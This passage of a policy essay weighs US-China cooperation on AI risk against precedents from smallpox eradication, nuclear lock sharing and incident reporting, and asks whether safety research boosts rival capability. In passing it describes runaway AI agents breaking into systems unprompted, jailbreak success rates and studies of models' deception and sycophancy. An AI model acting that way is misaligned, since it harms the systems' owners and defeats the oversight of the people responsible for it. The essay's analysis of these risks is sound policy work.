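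AI has no obvious end point, either. If every copy of a dangerous model disappeared tomorrow, people would still know how to build another. Smallpox has begun to share this problem. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, also from the WHO history, points out that the absence of cases does not mean the virus is extinct, and describes two laboratory-associated cases in Birmingham, England, in 1978. In 2016 Canadian researchers made live horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered by mail, according to *The Role of Brincidofovir in Preparation for a Potential Smallpox Outbreak*. Once people can build a virus from its genetic sequence, it could return even after the last patient recovers. Cooperation on AI would face this problem from the start, and governments would have to keep funding it without the promise of an end.

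### The Soviet smallpox weapon

The Soviet Union made smallpox into a weapon, so one superpower wanted the virus even though it was a shared danger. The paper on brincidofovir, an antiviral drug, cites Ken Alibek, a Soviet official who defected to the United States, for the claim that the Soviet programme produced tons of highly lethal virus.

The timing is less certain. *Progression of Pathogenic Events in Cynomolgus Macaques Infected with Variola Virus* says that the Soviet Union developed the weapon after eradication, but this is a medical paper that mentions the programme only in passing. An outbreak in 1971 suggests an earlier date. Ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three died. Soviet officials did not report the outbreak to the WHO. Thirty years later Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, said that the virus had come from a weapon test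 on an island in the sea. If he was right, the military was testing smallpox while Soviet factories were supplying the vaccine.

The eradication campaign even made smallpox more useful as a weapon, because more people grew up without immunity as countries stopped vaccinating. Eradication saved the United States money but also made it more vulnerable to a Soviet smallpox attack.

Smallpox was therefore never a purely external hazard, yet the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against it and succeeded. This weakens the argument that Washington and Beijing cannot cooperate on AI because both want it for their armed forces, since the same argument would have ruled out the smallpox campaign. The two sides also cooperated despite distrusting each other. The main research centres behind the campaign were in Moscow and Atlanta, and Sandakhchiev recalls in *We'd Better Think Twice Before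 Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that each side suspected the other of misusing such research for weapons. He is not a neutral witness, since he directed Vector, the Siberian institute that now holds Russia's stock of the virus, but there is little reason to doubt him on this point.

However, a clearly defined target evidently helps rivals act jointly much more than it helps them give up a dangerous thing that both find useful. The smallpox campaign required the Soviet Union to fight the disease in villages, which it could do without touching the virus in its freezers. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the superpowers signed in 1972 and which took effect in 1975, required the Soviet Union to give up its weapons, and it violated the convention. The two efforts overlapped in time and involved the same governments and the same germ. Joint action succeeded and mutual restraint failed,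 although the hazard was equally easy to identify in both cases.

Laboratory stocks of the smallpox virus remain a difficulty. By 1984 only two laboratories officially held the virus, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. In 1996 the WHO's members resolved to destroy these stocks in 1999, but the United States and Russia have kept them. The stocks could at least be distinguished from the disease spreading among people. It is hard to draw a similar line between civilian and military AI, because the same model may write software for both a bank and an air force.

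### Can negotiators carve out a part of AI risk?

Perhaps part of AI risk can be isolated even if the whole can't. The easiest part to isolate is the use of AI in nuclear command, because the system to protect is clearly defined and a government can keep AI from launching missiles without giving it up anywhere else. The two countries' 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons did roughly this. A broader agreement is harder to define. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is arguably involved in the decision, so the AI might not count as autonomous. The two armies could also disagree about which actions are major.

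The risk of AI helping people make biological weapons can be partly isolated, because someone who gets instructions from a model must still obtain a pathogen or the DNA to make one. Checks on orders of genetic material don't restrict any AI system, but they can't stop people from using pathogens they find in nature. Restricting what models may explain would stop more of these people, but it would also hinder vaccine researchers.

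Attacks by non-state groups are harder to define, because the definition depends on who the attacker is. In the first hours of a cyberattack, often nobody knows who is responsible, and a government may hide behind a criminal gang.

The freedom to act without supervision makes AI agents useful but also lets them get out of control, so it can't simply be removed. But when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, the break-in happens at a specific time and place, and the developer may have records of it. Two governments can agree to report incidents like this without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

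### What should count as an incident?

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up depends on this possibility, but they would need to settle which events to report. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September 2026 Bessent described an American proposal to cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. In the same newspaper's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor asks whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

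Three experts interviewed by VOA gave more definite answers. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggests one trigger should be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two governments would concentrate on events that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure.

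An example rule makes the differences clearer. Suppose the two governments combine Triolo's trigger with Chan's. Each must notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent has, without any person telling it to, gained unauthorized access to a system in the other country and either interrupted an essential service for at least an hour or caused losses of $10 million.

| Event | Must a government report it? | Why |
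|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes from a test in California and closes a Shanghai hospital's emergency department for six hours | Yes | It meets every condition |
| A runaway agent copies a million patient records from a Chinese government website and breaks nothing | No | It interrupts no service and causes no loss that anyone can price |
| A thousand runaway agents each cost a different Chinese company $50,000 | Only if the rule adds the losses together | The total is $50 million, but each loss is small |
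| A gang in China orders an agent to cut off an American city's electricity | No | A person gave the instruction |
| Thieves copy the parameters of an American frontier model | No | No agent has broken into anything |
| A laboratory finds that its unreleased model can plan a biological attack | No | Nothing has happened yet |

The second event is close to a real one, since Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The governments could cover such events by dropping the harm condition and using Triolo's trigger alone, but they might get far too many notices. If runaway agents caused 2,000 trivial intrusions across the border each year and four serious ones, the channel would carry five or six notices a day, of which about one in 500 mattered. Two levels would work better, with an immediate call for serious harm or any contact with nuclear command,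 and a monthly list of everything else. Like EMEP, the list would give both sides a regular count made by a common method. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes a similar benefit from a shared definition of an incident, which would let each country's monitoring system use the other's data. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep quiet.

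Sisson's category of deliberate attacks would cover the gang if the Chinese government knew about it. The unreleased model is the most worrying case in the table, and no rule about incidents will cover it. The governments would need a threshold for what a model can do, and they again have no unit to measure that in. Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, which is probably a better way to deal with such a model than an emergency line.

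A government may not believe a notice even if it meets the rule. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, doubts that either government has a clear way to assure the other that an incident of this kind is not a deliberate attack. A government that had launched an attack would also say that it had lost control of an agent. The claim is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, and if it includes a way to stop the agent. To send such a notice, a government must first hear from the company concerned. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading AI companies in both countries do not yet supply the necessary information.

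A government may also know what happened and decide to keep it secret. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the leak to a mix-up over a filter that workers had removed for cleaning. Officials blamed contaminated meat and turned away independent scientists, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only thirteen years later, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Any sensible definition of a reportable outbreak would have included it, but reporting it would have meant admitting that the plant was making a weapon banned by the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. An accident in a secret military AI project would give Washington or Beijing a similar reason to say nothing, even if they had carefully defined which accidents must be reported.

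## What nuclear safety technology did the United States share with rivals, and what did it withhold?

Sharing safety technology can expose military secrets, just as reporting an accident can. The United States knew how to make nuclear weapons harder to steal or to fire without orders, and it wanted its rivals' weapons to be just as secure, but explaining its methods might also reveal how its warheads worked. It shared some methods with Moscow in the 1960s and again in the 1990s, but turned down requests from China and Pakistan. This is the closest precedent for sharing AI safety methods, because the United States was helping to secure weapons that threatened it.

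### What the lock does

The best known of these technologies is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock for nuclear weapons. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists the threats it guards against: enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or are acting under pressure, and allies. Concern about allies was the original reason for the lock. Around 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, and visitors from Congress found that sometimes only one American sentry stood between an allied pilot and a bomb. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons.

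The early model, Category A, was an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code. It kept the weapon's arming circuit open until someone entered the code, and engineers could fit it to existing weapons. Four digits allow 10,000 combinations, so a thief who could try one every ten seconds would need at most 28 hours. A thief who understood the wiring might bypass the switch sooner, so the lock mainly gave troops time to recover the weapon.

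Designers built the later model, Category F, into the weapon itself. It has a longer code and disables the weapon after a few wrong attempts. Some modern locks also encrypt information that the warhead needs to detonate properly, so a thief who cuts out the lock still doesn't have a working bomb.

An engineer can understand the idea behind Category A from one sentence: the arming circuit has a coded switch, and the people who hold the weapon are not given the code. Category F takes much more explaining, because its designers have to know where a thief might cut, how each part behaves when tampered with, and how the warhead detonates. They could hardly teach this without discussing warheads.

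### Ding's explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with some rivals and withheld it from others. He uses archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases. He argues that sharing depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two countries' experts had already cooperated on technical matters.

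| | Little technical cooperation | Strong technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple technology | Soviet Union, 1961–63: shared | None of the four cases |
| Complex technology | China, 1990–99: withheld; Pakistan, 1998–2003: withheld | Russia, 1994–2007: shared |

Ding thinks rivals can share a complex technology only under two conditions. First, their experts must be able to pass on tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. An engineer who has spent years trying to defeat locks, for example, notices weaknesses that no manual lists. Second, each side must trust that the exchange will not expose a weakness of its own. The Americans might reveal a way to get past their own locks. The recipients might reveal how badly they guard their warheads, or install a device with a hidden switch that lets the United States disable the warheads. Pakistani officials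 feared that American technology might contain such a switch.

Experts who have worked together for years are more likely to meet both conditions. Strangers can share a simple idea, because the recipient can do the engineering alone and doesn't have to reveal anything in return.

### How Moscow learned about the lock

The Soviet case began while the Kennedy administration was putting locks on its own nuclear weapons. American officials realized that these locks would not stop a Soviet officer from firing a missile without orders. Americans would be safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the danger of an unauthorized launch easy to imagine.

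In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke about the American locks at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. The speech was public, so Soviet officials could read it. Americans then briefed Soviet experts in 1963, partly through Pugwash, a network of scientists from both blocs. They shared the general concept and published literature but not weapon designs, and Soviet engineers had to work out for themselves how to fit locks to their own warheads.

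The exchange required very little trust. The Soviet Union did not have to admit that its weapons lacked locks, or even say whether it was interested. The United States shared an idea that would not help anyone build a better bomb or open an American lock. Ding's theory explains well why such an exchange was possible just weeks after the two countries had nearly gone to war.

It is harder to tell how much the exchange helped. Soviet weapons later had coded locks, but Soviet leaders had always wanted tight control over their officers and might have ordered the locks anyway. The case shows that a government can safely tell a rival about a simple safety device, but not that doing so has much effect.

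The Russian case required far more contact. In 1992, just after the Soviet Union broke up, the heads of the American and Russian weapons laboratories began visiting each other. In 1994 the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, under which weapons scientists shared unclassified information about protecting warheads from accidents and theft. By then many of the scientists knew each other. They were also equals. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so each side had something to teach the other.

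### The exchanges with China

China asked for help with PALs well before Ding's Chinese case begins. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces the request to a visit by Harold Agnew in the early 1980s. Agnew had directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and had argued for the first American PALs after seeing the bases in Europe. His hosts showed him Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, which no Westerner had visited before, and asked for PAL technology. When Agnew passed the request to Washington, the Energy Department said that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help.

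The treaty was a weak reason, because it forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, and it counts China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, as a nuclear power. American secrecy laws were probably a bigger obstacle. The general concept had been public for almost twenty years, so the Chinese presumably wanted more detail, which an American engineer could not lawfully have given them.

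Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, tried to build a relationship that might make such conversations possible. In 1994 he and his colleagues told the Energy Department that China seemed to have designed its warheads mainly for reliability and to depend on careful handling for safety. The warheads did not appear to be "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation at a single point in the explosive around the core would not cause a significant nuclear explosion. Chinese scientists had shown interest in working on weapon safety and security. Hecker's team also thought that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. If so, the American refusal to share PALs had not kept China from getting them, and the United States had only missed a chance to learn about Chinese weapon safety.

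Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory in Mianyang that October. He recommended cooperation on basic science, civilian uses for defence laboratories, nonproliferation and weapon safety. The State Department approved a narrower programme on nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material, and officials from six agencies oversaw it. Hecker recalls that most people in Washington worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 experts from both countries spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to protect and track nuclear material.

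The worries had some basis. Chinese scientists told Hecker's group in 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. That same week, without Hecker's knowledge, China carried out a test at Lop Nur. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whose book Hecker cites, says the test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which later enabled China to build missiles that carry several warheads each. Zhang also reports that China's last test, in July 1996, proved a design with explosives that are hard to set off by accident. The safety claim was therefore at least partly true, but the same series of tests also helped China build more advanced warheads.

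The programme ended with the Cox Report. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology, and later also alleged spying at the nuclear laboratories. In a classified report completed in January 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons. Two months later the *New York Times* ran a story about a breach at Los Alamos, and the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. American agencies and Congress discouraged contact with Chinese scientists, and the Chinese government cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories.

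A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reached a more careful verdict in April 1999. It found that China had obtained classified information by spying and had probably developed its weapons faster as a result, but had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American ones. The panel also urged the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, since they might be valuable for safety. Hecker says Congress and the administration ignored this advice. He ran the laboratory at the centre of the scandal and helped start the exchanges, so he has an interest in the matter. But he accepts the panel's finding that China spied, and he thinks Lee's security violations were worse than the guilty plea suggests, so he is not simply defending his old colleagues.

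In 2004 the Chinese weapons scientists said they were willing to resume the exchanges. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, first wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, also favoured resuming, but he could get the Bush administration to agree only to the word "legal", not to "beneficial". The Obama administration would not put both statements in writing either, and the programme never resumed.

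Less sensitive work continued. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved the protection of radioactive materials at 11 facilities. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University programme that brought together nuclear experts from both countries between 2014 and 2020, partly to work on security against terrorists. In 2016 the two governments together opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), but the nonprofit still holds unofficial talks, and experts met at the centre in July 2026.

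### Was it complexity or politics?

Another explanation is that leaders refuse to help a rival when the political risk at home is too great. The Soviet case seems to count against this, since helping Moscow with its nuclear weapons would have looked very bad in December 1962. But the help came in a university speech, which carried little political risk, while sending engineers to Moscow to explain an American warhead would have caused an uproar. The risk may have been low because the technology was simple enough to describe in a speech, in which case the two explanations are hard to separate.

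China fits the political explanation better. According to Hecker, scientists in both countries wanted to work more closely, and the Chinese opened sites that no American had seen. Officials in Washington kept weapon safety off the programme from the start, and the reaction to the Cox Report ended what cooperation remained. The later dispute over the word "beneficial" had nothing to do with the complexity of locks. Ding could reply that politics prevented the technical cooperation that a complex technology needs. That is reasonable, but it means that technical cooperation depended on politics, so a theory that starts with cooperation leaves out an earlier cause.

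The other rival explanation, which fits all four outcomes fairly well, is that the United States withheld help where it might spread nuclear weapons. Neither the Soviet Union nor post-Soviet Russia needed American help to become a nuclear power. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and A. Q. Khan, one of its leading nuclear scientists, was secretly selling technology to other countries. China was already a nuclear power, but American officials feared what it might pass on.

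Still, the fear of proliferation doesn't explain why the United States shared only the general concept with the Soviet Union in 1963 but held a long exchange between laboratories with Russia thirty years later. Nor does it explain why the United States would deny a lock to a country that already has the bomb, unless explaining the lock would also reveal how the warhead works. That is true of Category F locks but hardly true of Category A locks, so the proliferation explanation is strongest when combined with Ding's distinction.

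Four cases are too few to settle the question. The only simple technology dates from the 1960s and the complex ones from the 1990s or later, so anything else that changed in between might explain the difference. The Russian and Chinese cases also differ in more than the strength of scientific ties. Russia was no longer an enemy, and Washington feared theft from Russia's poorly guarded stores of nuclear material. China had carried out only about 45 tests, so its scientists had more to learn from Americans than the reverse. A state that cares about relative gains would share with Russia and refuse China even if both had equally good ties with its laboratories.

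Tacit knowledge makes sharing more dangerous as well as more difficult. Hecker believes that China was less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories trained people and did research, which would stay useful much longer. China's main weapons laboratory later adopted much of the American approach, even without the exchanges. If Hecker is right, close contact that taught China a complex safety technology would also have taught it how to run a better weapons laboratory. Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese laboratory, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related matters. The laboratory was more interested in fundamental science. Ding's conditions describe when rivals can share a complex technology, but a government must still decide whether it wants to.

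### Which AI methods resemble which lock?

Some AI safety methods are ideas that a competent engineer could use after hearing them once. A company can require two people to approve any copying of a frontier model's parameters. It can make an AI agent stop and ask before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting a database. It can also store an agent's logs where the agent cannot alter them, which would have helped investigators after the break-in at Hugging Face. Like the Category A lock, these precautions reveal almost nothing about the system they protect. An American official could describe them in a speech, as McNaughton described the PAL, and Chinese engineers could adopt them without admitting that they had lacked them.

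Other methods are closer to Category F because developers build them into the model or adjust them to fit it. If an American company fully explained its filter for blocking questions about making biological weapons, it would have to show which questions the filter catches, and a careful reader could work out which ones it misses. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones takes a lot of trial and error, and much of what the engineers learn stays in their heads. They would have to work alongside Chinese engineers to pass it on, and the Chinese engineers could probably use the same skills to train models to do other things reliably.

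The same method can be safe or risky to share, depending on how much detail the recipient needs. The advice to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it is as simple as the first PAL, but the tests themselves may include the exact questions and techniques that draw out those abilities. Rating whole areas of AI safety work by how risky they are to share can therefore miss differences within an area. In the 1963 briefings, too, how much the Americans explained mattered more than whether the subject was nuclear weapons.

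The comparison is weaker in two respects. A nuclear weapon stays under guard, and the government that owns it wants the lock to work, whereas users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Even a complete transfer of American know-how would therefore protect only the models that Chinese developers keep on their own computers. Simple AI safety ideas are also less secret than the PAL was in 1962. Companies and academics publish many of them, so a rival may already know what a government offers to share.

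A simple safety method can still have strategic effects. A PAL does not make a weapon more powerful, but it made the United States more comfortable leaving nuclear weapons at allied bases. Similarly, a company that trusts its AI agents to stop before doing serious damage will be more willing to use them in banks and hospitals, and perhaps in armies. A government worried about a rival's lead could therefore have a reason to keep even a simple precaution to itself, although it would have to want the rival's agents to stay unsafe.

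Drawing on the PAL case, RAND suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical subjects and concentrate on procedures for managing risk or on reporting incidents, because help with safety might also advance Chinese AI. That would mean sharing only the equivalent of the early lock. But RAND also says the case shows how contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, and experts who discuss only procedures will not learn much about how their counterparts build and test models. The obvious compromise is to start with safe subjects and move on to sensitive ones. The American and Chinese weapons laboratories tried this in the 1990s, hoping that work on guarding nuclear material would build enough trust for work on weapon safety, but the Cox Report ended the attempt about two years after the first joint projects began.

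## Can AI safety research be shared without making a rival's AI more capable?

The American and Chinese weapons laboratories could tell which subjects were safe to share, because guarding plutonium has little to do with designing a warhead. This is harder in AI, because research that makes a model safer may also make it better at writing software or planning a cyberattack. This side effect is called a capability externality. If these externalities are large, Americans who teach Chinese engineers to build safer models also help China catch up.

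### One training method, two effects

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. The raw model has only learned to predict how a text continues. If someone types a question, it may reply with more questions, as though it were completing an exam paper. RLHF changes this in four steps:

1. People write good answers to a sample of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
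2. The model gives several answers to each of many new requests, and people choose the ones they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). An answer that scores one point more than its competitor should therefore win about 73 percent of the time.
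4. The first model answers more requests, and the developer adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps it from changing too much, since models otherwise drift towards strange answers that score well but that no person would choose.

The people in step 2 judge whole answers. They rate a refusal above instructions for building a bomb, and a program that runs above one that crashes. Both preferences go into the same score, so training makes the model better behaved and more useful at once. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained without it. The smaller model knew far less, but RLHF had trained it to do what people asked.

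Developers can partly separate making an AI safer from making it more capable. In 2023 researchers at Peking University had people judge helpfulness and harm separately and trained a model to score each, but the assistant they trained with both scores still became more helpful as well as less harmful. RAND points out that developers can use the same method to reward either support for freedom and equality or loyalty to Communist Party ideology.

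### Are more capable models also safer?

If safety and capability always rose together, nobody could share one without the other. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, to examine how closely the two are connected. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including school mathematics and medical questions. They then combined each model's results into one capability score, weighting the benchmarks to spread the models out as much as possible. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

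Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is identical, and −100 percent means it is reversed, so the most capable model is the least safe. For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40 percent as low.

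| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| It answers graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| People prefer its answers | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| It treats groups of people alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
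| It resists jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past its safeguards) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| It does not just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP biosecurity | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, score better on these benchmarks and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice called "safetywashing".

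Some of this overlap comes from loose labelling. GPQA, a science exam, counted as a safety benchmark because researchers use it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, counted as a measure of alignment with human preferences. But *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, uses Chatbot Arena ratings to measure general capability. It finds a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety.

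The result also depends on how researchers calculate a safety score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and decides which are unsafe. Models' main scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a test of general knowledge. When Wang and colleagues counted only how often a model correctly cleared a harmless record, the correlation was 0.16. The main score is also a poor measure of safety, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. Small samples are misleading too. The correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 when the researchers had results for only nine models.

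*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those for the same capability usually rank models in a similar order, but those for the same safety concept do not. A concept like safety may have several parts, so this disagreement does not necessarily mean the benchmarks are bad. The definition of safety is also changing. Researchers have generally counted a refusal as the safe response to a harmful question, but some now want a safe answer to be helpful as well, for example by explaining the refusal, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). Under that definition, a safety score depends partly on helpfulness.

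These correlations compare different models, so they do not directly measure a capability externality. A government considering whether to share a method needs to know what it does to a single model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, provides some evidence on this, reporting that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability much more than a general gain in capability would have. The best check is to test the same model's safety and capability before and after such training.

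### When the models do the safety research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* is an August 2026 study from a research programme at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In the study, AI agents proposed training methods and data to correct ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods substantially reduced these faults and left general capability largely intact. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had practised on.

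For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. According to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score on deception and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would therefore reach 94 with the agents' method and 68 with the researchers'. The comparison was uneven because the agents could test and revise their methods repeatedly while each researcher had a single attempt, and Anthropic was reporting on its own model.

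Existing benchmarks could measure all ten faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where results are hard to check, automated research could contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, and developers would then trust a model they shouldn't. Methods like the agents' would need careful testing before anyone shared them with a rival.

If these methods hold up, they would be good candidates for sharing, since they improve behaviour and add little ability. But finding them took a very capable model, and neither government wants to give the other its best model. A country with weaker AI may therefore also fall behind in safety research, and American policies that slow China's AI could slow its safety research too. If China has a model nearly as good as the best American one, however, it can probably find similar methods itself, and the United States gains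 little by keeping them secret.

### Four risks of working with a rival

A government may have reasons to refuse joint work even if it has no capability externality. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, distinguishes four risks:

- Joint research could raise the frontier, making the most advanced models more capable and perhaps more dangerous.
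- It could help the rival more, so that a leader loses ground even though both sides learn something.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology. To estimate what an AI-assisted cyberattack would do to a power grid, for example, researchers need to know the grid's weak points.
- It could give a partner an opening to do harm, such as a chance to hide a back door in shared software.

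The paper rates four areas of research by how far they carry these risks.

| Area | Rating | Reason | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computation a developer used | Less challenging | Confirming a known claim rarely teaches anyone to build a better model | Inspectors may see sensitive hardware, or a partner may build in a way to cheat |
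| Protocols: agreed procedures and standards | Less challenging | They mostly write down what both sides already know, and nobody needs access to a model | A state may push for standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computing power | More challenging | A partner can use the same tools to build more capable models, or tamper with them | General testing software reveals little, and Britain and Singapore have developed examples |
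| Evaluations: tests of what models can and will do | More challenging | Techniques that draw out a model's best performance can improve it, and some tests involve national secrets | Tests for false or biased statements are much less sensitive |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments of risk only, and the paper deliberately leaves open how much good each kind of cooperation would do. Protocols are rated as lower risk partly because they demand little. A standard that only recorded what both countries already did would be safe to share but would change nothing. Evaluations may deserve a better rating, since the researchers think they are unlikely to advance frontier AI capabilities directly.

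### How much should the United States share?

In January 2025, RAND advised avoiding technical subjects because safety research can spread capability in three ways. Some methods, like reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), make models both safer and more capable. Others can be repurposed, as when a developer uses a test of skill at cyberattacks to train a model in that skill. Insights from safety research can also help developers build better models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inner workings of models, largely to find evidence that a system is safe, but in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Such designs are especially useful to developers short of computing power, as Chinese companies are under American export controls.

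Sharing procedures gives away much less. The two countries could compare how they manage risk, where they set "red lines" for dangerous capabilities and how they run safety institutes. The United States might learn more than it shared, because all three AI regulations China had at the time required some form of incident reporting. RAND concedes that even these exchanges could make China more willing to use AI in dangerous settings, much as better brakes can encourage people to drive faster.

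Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques eventually. RAND argues that even so, a lead of a few months could be important, especially if AI progress accelerates. But by the same reasoning, a few months' delay in sharing safety techniques could also be important, because a powerful Chinese model could lack safeguards during that time that American engineers could have explained.

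In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Knight and Singer (2026) argue for sharing more. They want the two countries to discuss how to look for dangers without disclosing what they find. Experts could compare how they organize red teams, including those that use language models in place of human testers. They could also discuss how to run laboratory studies safely and how to build safeguards outside a model, such as content filters and limits on what an agent may do. Each country would withhold the tactics that make a model misbehave, the biological knowledge that makes a model dangerous, and any safeguard that requires access to a model's inner workings.

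Knight and Singer base their case partly on the weakness of Chinese safeguards. They cite American government research in which one version of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard jailbreaks got harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, versus 8 percent for comparable American models. A rival government is not a neutral tester, but China's state-backed Shanghai AI Lab also found biological and chemical risks in most of the 18 models it tested in July 2025.

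One objection to both proposals is that the safest things to share may be the least useful. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a framework that the Shanghai laboratory developed with Concordia, a Beijing AI safety organization. The framework already requires tests for extreme risks before a model's release, so American advice to test models would add little for Chinese developers who follow it. Better tests would help them, but much of what makes a test better is the detail that Knight and Singer would withhold.

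Knight and Singer's preference for external safeguards has a similar drawback, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filters out. Safeguards inside the model would do more, though a determined user might undo them. For example, a developer can leave material about dangerous pathogens out of the training data or train the model to forget it. Because these methods remove an ability, sharing them should do almost nothing to make a rival's AI more capable. Yet Knight and Singer's rule, which protects trade secrets better than it separates safety from capability, would put at least some of them off-limits.

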